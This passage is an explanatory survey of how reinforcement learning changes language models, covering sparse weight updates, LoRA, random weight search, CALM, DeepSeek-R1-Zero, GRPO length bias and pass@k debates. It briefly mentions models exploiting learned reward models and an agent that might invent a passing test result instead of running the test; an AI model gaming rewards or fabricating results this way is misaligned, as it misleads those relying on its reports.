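*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning does not update all of a model's weights, even though it usually allows every weight to change. The paper contrasts this with the common assumption that large changes in behaviour, such as learning to reason or to follow safety rules, require substantial changes to the weights.

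Researchers disagree about whether numerical precision explains the unchanged weights. Many programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, adjacent values in this format are about 0.00012 apart. A common learning rate for GRPO is 0.000001, and the Adam optimizer changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the program stores only the 16-bit value, rounding erases such a change. If it also keeps a more precise copy, the 16-bit value changes after about 60 steps in the same direction.

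Comparing the 16-bit values could therefore make a model look partly unchanged even if training had moved nearly every weight slightly. Alternatively, the useful changes may be concentrated in part of the network. Comparing high-precision copies would help distinguish these explanations, which matters to anyone hoping to find the trained skill in a particular set of weights.

The number of changed weights is also a weak predictor of how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicted forgetting more consistently than the size, sparsity or rank of the weight changes. Rank measures how many independent directions the changes use.

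### How much a reward can teach

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the changes deliberately. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. The scaling factor γ is fixed. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers for it.

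*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank LoRA fell behind once it seemed to run out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full training. The researchers ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

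They explain the result by how little information a reward carries. A worked solution gives the model a target for every token, while a reward of 1 or 0 conveys at most one bit for the whole attempt. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 version had about 3 million trainable parameters, almost ten times as many. By the same estimate, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a small LoRA could reproduce that result too, but did not test this.

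Other work has reduced the number of trainable parameters much further. According to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), a method called TinyLoRA needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters to train a model from rewards than from examples. Morris and colleagues (2026) reported training a model to do mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters.

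A small update can still change behaviour visibly. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder problems, both the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions wrote longer reasoning, checked their answers and backtracked after mistakes. An update of thirteen parameters cannot store much mathematics, so nearly all of the knowledge these models use must come from pretraining. The updates change how and when the models use that knowledge.

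A success-or-failure reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and only if the two outcomes are equally likely. An attempt provides 0.14 bits on average at a success rate of 2%, and about 0.00002 bits at a success rate of one in a million. An agent trained from scratch needs far more information than a pretrained one because it has to learn everything from its own experience, but its rewards usually provide far less. AlphaGo Zero avoided this shortage by using search to produce a training target for every move.

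### Random changes to a pretrained model

If a useful update can be so small, random changes to the weights might sometimes produce one. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested this on several pretrained Qwen2.5 models, making 500 copies of each with a small random number added to every weight. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, none of the altered copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat the original, while 64% of the copies of the 32-billion-parameter model did. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% for the smaller model to 60% for the larger one.

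The better copies were mostly specialists. A random change that improved a copy's mathematics might worsen its chemistry, and the copies' rankings on different tasks became less similar as the models grew. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a "thicket" of such specialists, which are rare and hard to find around small models.

They turned this observation into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 random guesses about how to change the weights, scores each altered copy on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50. For a new question, all 50 copies answer and the most common answer wins. There are no gradients, and no guess depends on any other. Gan and Isola gave PPO and GRPO the same amount of training computation:

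| Model and task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, competition mathematics | 58.6% | 64.1% | 64.6% | 68.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B base, short Python programs | 29.1% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 40.5% |

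RandOpt did better than PPO and GRPO in three of these five cases, but it gave 50 answers to each question while they gave one. When Gan and Isola also used voting over 50 answers for PPO and GRPO, both methods' scores with OLMo 3 7B Instruct on Countdown rose to about 79%. RandOpt was much less effective with only its best copy than with 50. However, the researchers also trained the original model to imitate the group of copies. This raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 79.8% to 84.3% with a single answer, compared with 87.1% for the 50 votes.

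Part of the gain came from formatting. GSM8K answers had to follow a particular marker, and the original model sometimes found the right number but put it in the wrong place. For the 3-billion-parameter model, fixing such errors accounted for 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's final accuracy of 86.7%. Questions that the original model had got the wrong answer to accounted for another 12.3 points. Formatting also accounted for a large share of GRPO's gains, so a higher benchmark score can overstate how much either method improved a model's reasoning.

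### Nearby specialists or better voting

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains but found that they did not depend on searching all the model's weights. On Countdown, random changes to all the weights of OLMo 3 7B Instruct raised its score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Changing only one component in its first layer recovered at least 85% of that gain.

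They then left the weights unchanged and made each "copy" by adding fixed random adjustments to the model's token scores, which made some tokens slightly more likely than before throughout every answer. As in RandOpt, the researchers selected the best copies and combined their answers by voting. On competition mathematics, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random weight changes with the same number of guesses reached 74.7%. In a broader comparison with 5,000 guesses, the two approaches did not differ to a statistically significant degree on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six.

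Ordinary voting explained much of the gain for strong models. Sampling OLMo 3 7B Instruct repeatedly and taking the most common answer gave 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for 5,000 random weight changes. Gan and Isola reported only 66.8% for voting with the same model and task, so their comparison probably understated what voting can achieve. Selecting weight changes did help weaker models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached at most 34.3% on Countdown with ordinary voting, compared with 37.4% with selected weight changes.

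These findings weaken the case that RandOpt works because there are many specialists near the pretrained weights. Random changes to the weights may help just by making the model's answers more varied, so that selection and voting can then improve the result. But Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and their language experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest density of specialists at 32 billion.

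In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also repeated the random search and investigated why it sometimes succeeds. They first trained models by learning one vector for each layer and adding it to that layer's activations, or internal signals, regardless of the input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while a rank-8 LoRA reached 74.5%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA 9.2 million. These models learned from labelled examples, so the evidence about reinforcement learning is indirect. However, Sinii and colleagues (2025) had already used rewards to train one vector per layer for mathematics.

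For nine other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could scale or rotate the vectors before the behaviour disappeared. They then tried 300 random changes to the weights, kept the best 20, and tested those on new examples. The search never found an improved copy for the behaviours that tolerated the least variation, but it succeeded for 17% of the combinations of model and behaviour among those that tolerated the most. Random search therefore seems to work when many different changes would produce the desired result, though it usually failed even for the behaviours that tolerated the most variation. On GSM8K, it found improved copies for 12 of the 18 models.

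### What a blank network lacks

Under either explanation, RandOpt would not help a network without pretraining. Voting cannot help when the answers are random tokens, and Gan and Isola found that RandOpt scored near zero on Countdown for networks of every size without pretraining. It also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters. The gains began to grow quickly around 1.5 billion parameters.

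In a simpler experiment, Gan and Isola pretrained a small network to continue curves, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, then made 1,000 copies, each with a random change to its weights. The copies continued the same starting points in many recognizable ways, and some fitted a given straight line much better than the original did. In a network without pretraining, small changes to the weights had almost no effect on the output, and larger ones produced varied output but no good continuations. A network pretrained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes brought no improvement.

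Some skills require more pretraining than others before a language model can be adapted to use them. Gröger and colleagues trained their vectors on copies of OLMo 2 7B saved during pretraining. On the copy saved after 9 billion tokens, the vectors raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. Until about 105 billion tokens, the adapted model did no better on science questions and several other kinds of task than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

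The model also needed a less complex update after more pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a rank-8 LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the simpler vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors did about as well as the LoRA.

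## How reinforcement learning turns a text predictor into an agent

A language model can often explain how to fix a faulty program before it can fix one itself. It gives the explanation in a single answer, without finding out whether the advice works. An agent has to choose an action, read the result and choose again, perhaps fifty times, until the program runs correctly. A model can learn some of the skills this requires from text, but it needs practice to learn others.

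### Describing a task and completing it

| What the agent has to do | What text can teach | What practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose actions | Which commands exist and what they are for | Which plausible command works best in this environment |
| Read results | What an error message usually means | Which parts of the output matter for the next step |
| Recover from errors | How people fix common mistakes | How to get out of the mistakes this model tends to make |
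| Persist | That hard problems can take several attempts | When another attempt is likely to succeed |
| Stop | What finished work looks like | When the work will pass the final check |

Recovering from mistakes probably depends on practice more than the other skills do. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote, so it does not have to deal with the consequences of its own wrong guesses. Much published text also leaves out failed attempts. Fine-tuning on recorded attempts can help, but the mistakes in those recordings may differ from the ones the model makes.

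Suppose a task has 30 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent then completes the task 21% of the time. Noticing and repairing half of its errors raises the success rate to 47%, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 86%. An agent can therefore complete many more tasks by repairing its errors, without getting any better at the individual steps.

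### CALM and text adventure games

An early experiment with text adventure games gives a rough idea of what each kind of training contributes. In these games, the player types commands and reads what happens. Zork I recognizes 697 words, enough for more than 200 billion four-word commands, but only a tiny fraction of those commands have any effect. In one room, the best command is "move rug", which uncovers a trapdoor.

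Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 426 transcripts of people playing text adventure games. The resulting model, CALM, suggested 30 commands at each step of 28 games that were not in those transcripts. A second network chose among the suggestions. It learned from the game's score to estimate the future reward of each command, much as DQN did for joystick actions in Atari games. It started from scratch in every game and trained for a million steps, while CALM's weights stayed fixed.

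| Version | Average share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| CALM with the trained second network | 9.4% |
| The same, but without GPT-2's pretraining | 6.8% |
| CALM with a random choice among its suggestions | 1.8% |

Without training on the transcripts of people playing, GPT-2 did not produce commands that the games could parse. Pretraining on general text was therefore not enough by itself, though it improved the result when combined with the transcripts. Learning from rewards mattered most in this comparison, since choosing at random from the same suggestions gave less than a fifth of the score. Yao and colleagues ran the two weaker versions only once per game, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

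After training, the agent still played well below the best play it had found. If it had reliably repeated that play, its average score would have been 14.7%.

### Yao's argument in "The Second Half"

Shunyu Yao, the first author of the CALM paper, later used it as an example in a broader argument about reinforcement learning. His essay *The Second Half* (2025) makes the argument in six steps:

1. Reinforcement learning has three components: the algorithm, the environment and the agent's priors.
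2. Researchers concentrated on algorithms for a long time, although an algorithm's performance often depended heavily on the environment.
3. Better environments were not enough. OpenAI turned games and websites into training environments and succeeded at Dota 2, but it did not come close to solving computer use, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another.
4. Language pretraining supplied the missing prior. This was enough for chatbots and web agents but worked less well for computer control and video games, which are further from internet text.
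5. Reasoning lets an agent use its knowledge of language in these less familiar settings too.
6. With good priors, and with reasoning added to the available actions, the algorithm may be the least important component.

The first three steps fit the history of agents trained from scratch. OpenAI Five became superhuman at Dota 2, but nothing it learned would have helped it with tasks outside the game, such as booking a flight.

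Yao uses CALM as his example for the fourth step. He recalls that the agent needed millions of training steps for a single game and did not transfer to new ones, whereas people can play an unfamiliar game reasonably well immediately. In his research slides, *Language Agents*, he also writes that agents that learn by trial and error need millions of training iterations and are hard to generalize.

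In the original experiment, only part of the system transferred to new games. CALM made useful suggestions in 28 games it had never seen, but the researchers trained a new network for each game to choose among the suggestions. They also kept CALM's weights fixed so that it would not become too specialized in one game. The experiment therefore does not show whether a language model trained directly on rewards from many games would have played new ones better.

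Yao's conclusion about algorithms is also too strong for long tasks, because the choice between PPO and GRPO still mattered in the command-line experiments discussed earlier.

### Reasoning and the infinitely many empty boxes

The fifth step, letting the agent write thoughts as well as commands, is the least obvious. An agent in a dungeon might consider only commands such as "open chest 3 with key 1". In Yao's account, it can also write that it needs a weapon, that none is visible, and that there may be one in a locked chest. In *Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced ReAct, a method that alternates such thoughts with actions.

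A thought changes nothing in the dungeon, and the number of possible thoughts is unlimited. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but if someone adds infinitely many empty boxes, it is worth nothing. Adding thoughts to an agent's actions looks like adding empty boxes. Yao answers that the agent has seen such boxes in many other games, and that opening them prepares it to choose better. He calls this an intuitive explanation and apologizes for not fully making sense of the point.

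With n extra empty boxes, a uniformly random choice is worth $1,000,000/(n + 2) on average, or $10,000 when n is 98. But if an agent's prior always gives the right box a probability of 0.5, its choice is worth $500,000 on average, however many empty boxes there are. Similarly, a pretrained model can write fluent sentences even though nearly all possible sequences of tokens are nonsense.

This shows only that the extra boxes need not do any harm. To see how they could help, let z be a thought, s the situation and a an action. The probability of the action is then

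π(a | s) = Σ π(z | s) · π(a | s, z)

where the sum runs over all thoughts. A thought leaves the world unchanged but becomes part of the text that the model reads before it acts. Suppose the agent has a useful thought 40% of the time and then chooses the right box 90% of the time. Otherwise it chooses correctly half the time. Its overall success rate is 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.5, or 66%. If the same thoughts were misleading and reduced its chance to 10%, the overall rate would be 34%.

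Reinforcement learning can then make useful thoughts more common without scoring them directly. In the first case, useful thoughts appear in 40% of all attempts but 55% of the successful ones, so they receive more than their share of the reinforcement.

Reasoning therefore helps only if the model already produces useful thoughts some of the time, its actions depend on those thoughts, and the situation contains a clue. If an agent must pick the right one of two identical closed boxes with no other information, thinking cannot raise its chance above 50%. Reasoning can help in Yao's dungeon because the agent can combine what it sees with general knowledge about weapons, keys and chests.

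The objection about empty boxes still holds for a network with random weights. Such a network would almost never write a sensible thought, and even if it did, the thought would not usefully guide its next action.

Yao also claims that reasoning helps agents generalize. This is plausible because the thought "I need a key" applies to many more games than the action "open chest 3 with key 1" does. But the essay supports the claim with examples of successful systems, including o1's successors and R1, rather than with an experiment that changes only whether the agent reasons.

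### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero learned to write longer and more useful reasoning from rewards alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

The prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between a pair of markers. A program gave two rewards with equal weight:

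- **Accuracy:** whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, or whether code passed a set of tests.
- **Format:** whether the reasoning appeared between the right markers.

Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in their experience, a model learns to exploit them during large-scale training.

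Each GRPO step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. The small KL penalty did little to keep the model close to its original behaviour over the whole run, because the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

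The answers also became much longer, although no reward depended on length. If working through more steps makes a correct answer more likely, the accuracy reward is enough to favour longer reasoning. When the researchers raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, both accuracy and average length jumped.

During training, the model began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. In one solution, it stopped partway through the algebra, called this an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had developed reasoning strategies nobody had taught it.

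R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since a correct answer earned the same reward however the reasoning was written. For the later R1 model, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

### Had the base model already learned to correct itself?

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this self-correction was new to R1-Zero. They gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found that it already reconsidered its work in a fair number of answers. In one, it wrote that it should wait because it was overthinking the problem. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but answers with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

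DeepSeek's description of the pretraining data makes this less surprising. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, but Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and that the base model had therefore seen many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also included answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Liu and colleagues also question what the growing length of answers means. The form of GRPO they examined divides each answer's update by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token receives −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. The weaker penalty per token favours long wrong answers over short ones.

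They removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers still grew longer as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. Some of the growth therefore seems to come from useful reasoning and some from the algorithm. The researchers did not retrain DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they could not measure how much each contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's answers.

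An unsuitable prompt can also make the starting model look weaker than it is. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when it received only the question, but 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought the model to about 40% with either prompt. That is a gain of about 32 points from the lower score and about 7 from the higher one, so much of the larger gain came from recovering ability that the prompt had suppressed.

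Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" across many more models, including 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly ever used it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and used "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. The base model's low score was partly due to the prompt. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on written reasoning adopted the word, although their base models had lacked it.

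Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains without the word "wait" as a visible sign of reflection, and models usually pick up the word from training data. A model that rarely writes it may still check its own work. Qwen models could verify and backtrack before reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison with Llama found, even though Qwen2.5 base models almost never write "wait".

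Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word and similar expressions were related to real mistakes. They gave models partly finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether each model reacted within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo 3's reactions distinguished faulty solutions from correct ones better, though the model also became quicker to react in general. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have made an inherited habit more useful as well as more frequent.

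### One training episode for a coding agent

R1-Zero wrote one long answer to each problem and received no new information while it worked. A coding agent alternates between writing and reading. Suppose its task is to fix a program that rejects 29 February as a date:

1. A program creates a fresh copy of the code in an isolated environment. The agent receives the bug report and a list of tools for running commands, editing files and submitting its work.
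2. The agent writes a short thought and a command to search for the function that reads dates. Generation pauses while the program runs the command and adds the output to the text.
3. The agent reads the function, edits it and runs the existing tests. One fails, and the error message shows that the edit broke dates in other years.
4. The agent undoes part of the edit, tries another fix and runs the tests again. They all pass, so it submits.
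5. The program runs a final set of tests that the agent has not seen. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

The complete record might have 30,000 tokens, of which the agent wrote only 6,000. The rest are file contents, test results and error messages. With REINFORCE, the update is proportional to

Σₜ mₜ · A · ∇ log π(tokenₜ | all earlier text)

where A is the advantage of the whole attempt, and mₜ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for everything else. The outputs still influence training because the agent reads them before choosing its next tokens, but they do not count as its actions.

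The REINFORCE gradient has no term for the environment's behaviour, because that behaviour does not depend on the weights. But a language model can also assign a probability to every token of a test result, so the training program has to mask those tokens out of the loss. Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the agent to write the test results itself, and it might later invent a passing result instead of running the test.

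Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts and two of them pass. The advantage is 1.73 for each passing attempt and −0.58 for each failing one, and every token the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. In the example above, the faulty first edit therefore gets as much credit as the later repair.

Comparing attempts corrects some of this. If both passing attempts and only one of the six failing attempts ran the tests before submitting, that action's total is 2 · 1.73 − 0.58, or 2.9, so it becomes more likely. An early submission that appears only in failing attempts becomes less likely. A single reward at the end can therefore teach an agent to check its work, persist and stop at the right time. But if all eight attempts begin with the same faulty edit, the positive and negative updates for that edit cancel out, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages it.

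The length bias that Liu and colleagues describe could also affect agents. If the program divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length in tokens, an agent that fails after fifty turns gets a weaker penalty per token than one that fails after five. Training would then favour long failed attempts over short ones, even if the extra turns never lead to a solution.

### When the reasoning stops mattering

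*RAGEN* (2025) studied how language-model agents develop during this kind of multi-turn training, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) concerns a failure it calls reasoning collapse. The two-box example suggests one way an agent's reasoning could lose its value. Once the agent takes the same action whatever it has written, good and bad thoughts lead to the same reward, so training doesn't favor the good ones. The agent could then keep writing fluent reasoning that has little to do with its task.

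A related problem arises when an agent settles too early on one way of working. Its attempts at a task become almost identical, so they usually earn the same reward and leave GRPO with no successful alternative to reinforce.

### Mid-training and the path from R1-Zero to R1

Mid-training can raise the success rate of an agent that rarely succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. The training text might include records of tool use that show errors and their repairs. CALM's game transcripts served a similar purpose, since GPT-2 could not produce usable commands without them.

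The clearest measurements concern mathematics. Kou and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers have released copies from each stage of training:

| Stage | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The mid-training data included written reasoning, which the developers had added in preparation for reinforcement learning. About 60% of the improvement in accuracy, and the first regular use of "wait", came before the model received any rewards. Because the stages differ in many ways, we can't tell from this comparison which data were responsible. Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model, but worked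 much better after further pretraining on mathematical text.

R1 shows how developers can combine supervised examples and rewards after pretraining. Guo and colleagues again started from DeepSeek-V3-Base but alternated two rounds of supervised fine-tuning with two rounds of reinforcement learning. The table compares the stages on AIME, on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing, and on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix reported problems in real software:

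| Model | AIME 2024 | Aider-Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 12.2% | 43.2% |
| R1 after a small first round of fine-tuning | 59.0% | 6.7% | 39.6% |
| After the first round of reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| After the second round of fine-tuning | 78.1% | 44.8% | 45.6% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 53.3% | 49.2% |

The first round of fine-tuning used thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The second round of fine-tuning produced the largest gain in code editing, which the researchers attribute to the software engineering data and other examples added in that round.

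For the first round of reinforcement learning, they also set GRPO's clip parameter ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. A token's probability could then grow to 11 times its previous value before the clip removed its gradient, compared with 1.2 times in the usual setting. They report that a low value removed the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher value could make training unstable.

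SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three tests to the coding episode above, and the finished R1 scored only six points higher on it than R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. R1 also could not use search engines or calculators. It had become very good at reasoning towards an answer but had little practice at acting, reading the result and trying again.

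The line between pretraining and this later training is less clear in newer open-weight models. Kou and colleagues found that all four Qwen3.5 base models they tested already wrote "wait" regularly, as did other base models whose pretraining had included written reasoning. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model scored 88.1% on MATH-500, compared with 92.1% for the finished version. Comparing such a model before and after reinforcement learning therefore misses much of what it learned about reasoning in pretraining.

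## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

R1-Zero became much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning, but its base model could already solve some of the same problems and sometimes reconsidered its work. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or brings out abilities it already had. They disagree partly because they use the word "ability" for several different things.

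### Four kinds of change

Suppose an agent can search an encyclopedia and has to answer questions such as which country the director of a certain film comes from. Training could change its behaviour in four ways:

| Change | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour becomes more reliable | Right in 60% of attempts | Right in 95% |
| A rare behaviour becomes common | Right once in 200 attempts | Right in 90% |
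| Known skills combine in a new way | Can look up a director or a nationality, but practically never uses one result in the next search | Chains the two searches routinely |
| A new skill appears | Cannot search or read the results | Does both |

Pass@k helps tell these changes apart. A behaviour that succeeds once in 200 attempts already has a pass@256 of 72%, so making it common raises pass@1 far more than pass@256. A new combination or a new skill should raise both. Researchers use "sharpening" for a rise in pass@1 without a rise in pass@k at large k, and "expansion" for a rise in both. Pass@k cannot distinguish a new combination from a new skill, because in both cases the trained model solves problems that the starting model never solved.

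### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current training on verifiable rewards does not give models new reasoning abilities. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model that can solve a problem should succeed at least once in many attempts, so pass@k at large k shows which problems are within its reach.
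2. If reinforcement learning taught new abilities, the trained model would solve more problems than the base model at large k.
3. In fact, the trained model does better when k is small, but the base model overtakes it as k grows.
4. The base model can also solve almost every problem that the trained model solves, and it gives the trained model's answers a high probability.
5. Training has therefore made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

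The researchers found this crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The table follows a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
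|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points. Some of the late drop in pass@256 may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems.

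Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. On new problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% after training, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. These results support the claim that training adds little at large k, but not the claim that it always lowers pass@k there. On new problems, even the best trained model's pass@1 was 41 points below the base model's pass@256.

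The researchers compared which problems the models solved before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

The evidence from probabilities is weaker. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, on 16 answers to each of two problems. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. But one decisive token with a probability of one in 10,000 would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by less than 1%. An answer can therefore have low perplexity even if training changed a token that decided the outcome. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the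 effect of reinforcement learning to a few such decisions that the base model would not make.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Comparing pass@k at large k can therefore show when training has expanded the range of problems a model can solve.

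### Lucky guesses and unlimited attempts

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). In programming, that 1% probably reflects real ability, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. In mathematics, the check usually covers only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, 64% with 1,024 and nearly all of them with 8,192.

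To see how much guessing mattered, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing easily guessed problems, they found correct reasoning from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. Most of the base model's rare successes on these problems were therefore real, although the AIME sample is very small.

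Guessing could still explain part of the base model's advantage at large k. Training makes a model's answers more consistent, so it makes fewer different guesses over the same number of attempts. But the crossover also appears in programming, where guessing hardly helps.

Allowing unlimited attempts would make the test meaningless. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, so even a network with random weights would eventually solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. But the conclusion can depend on the limit. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to 50%. The starting model would almost certainly fail within 100 attempts but succeed within 100,000, so the same training would seem to have added an ability under the lower limit and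 made an existing one more reliable under the higher limit.

### Questions gained and lost

An average can hide gains on some questions that losses on others cancel out. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore compared starting and trained models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. Most comparisons gave each model thousands of attempts per question:

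| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Luck affects these counts. If two equally good models each solve a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, and each gets 1,000 attempts, the question has a 23% chance of counting as gained and a 23% chance of counting as lost. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it is very unlikely to explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

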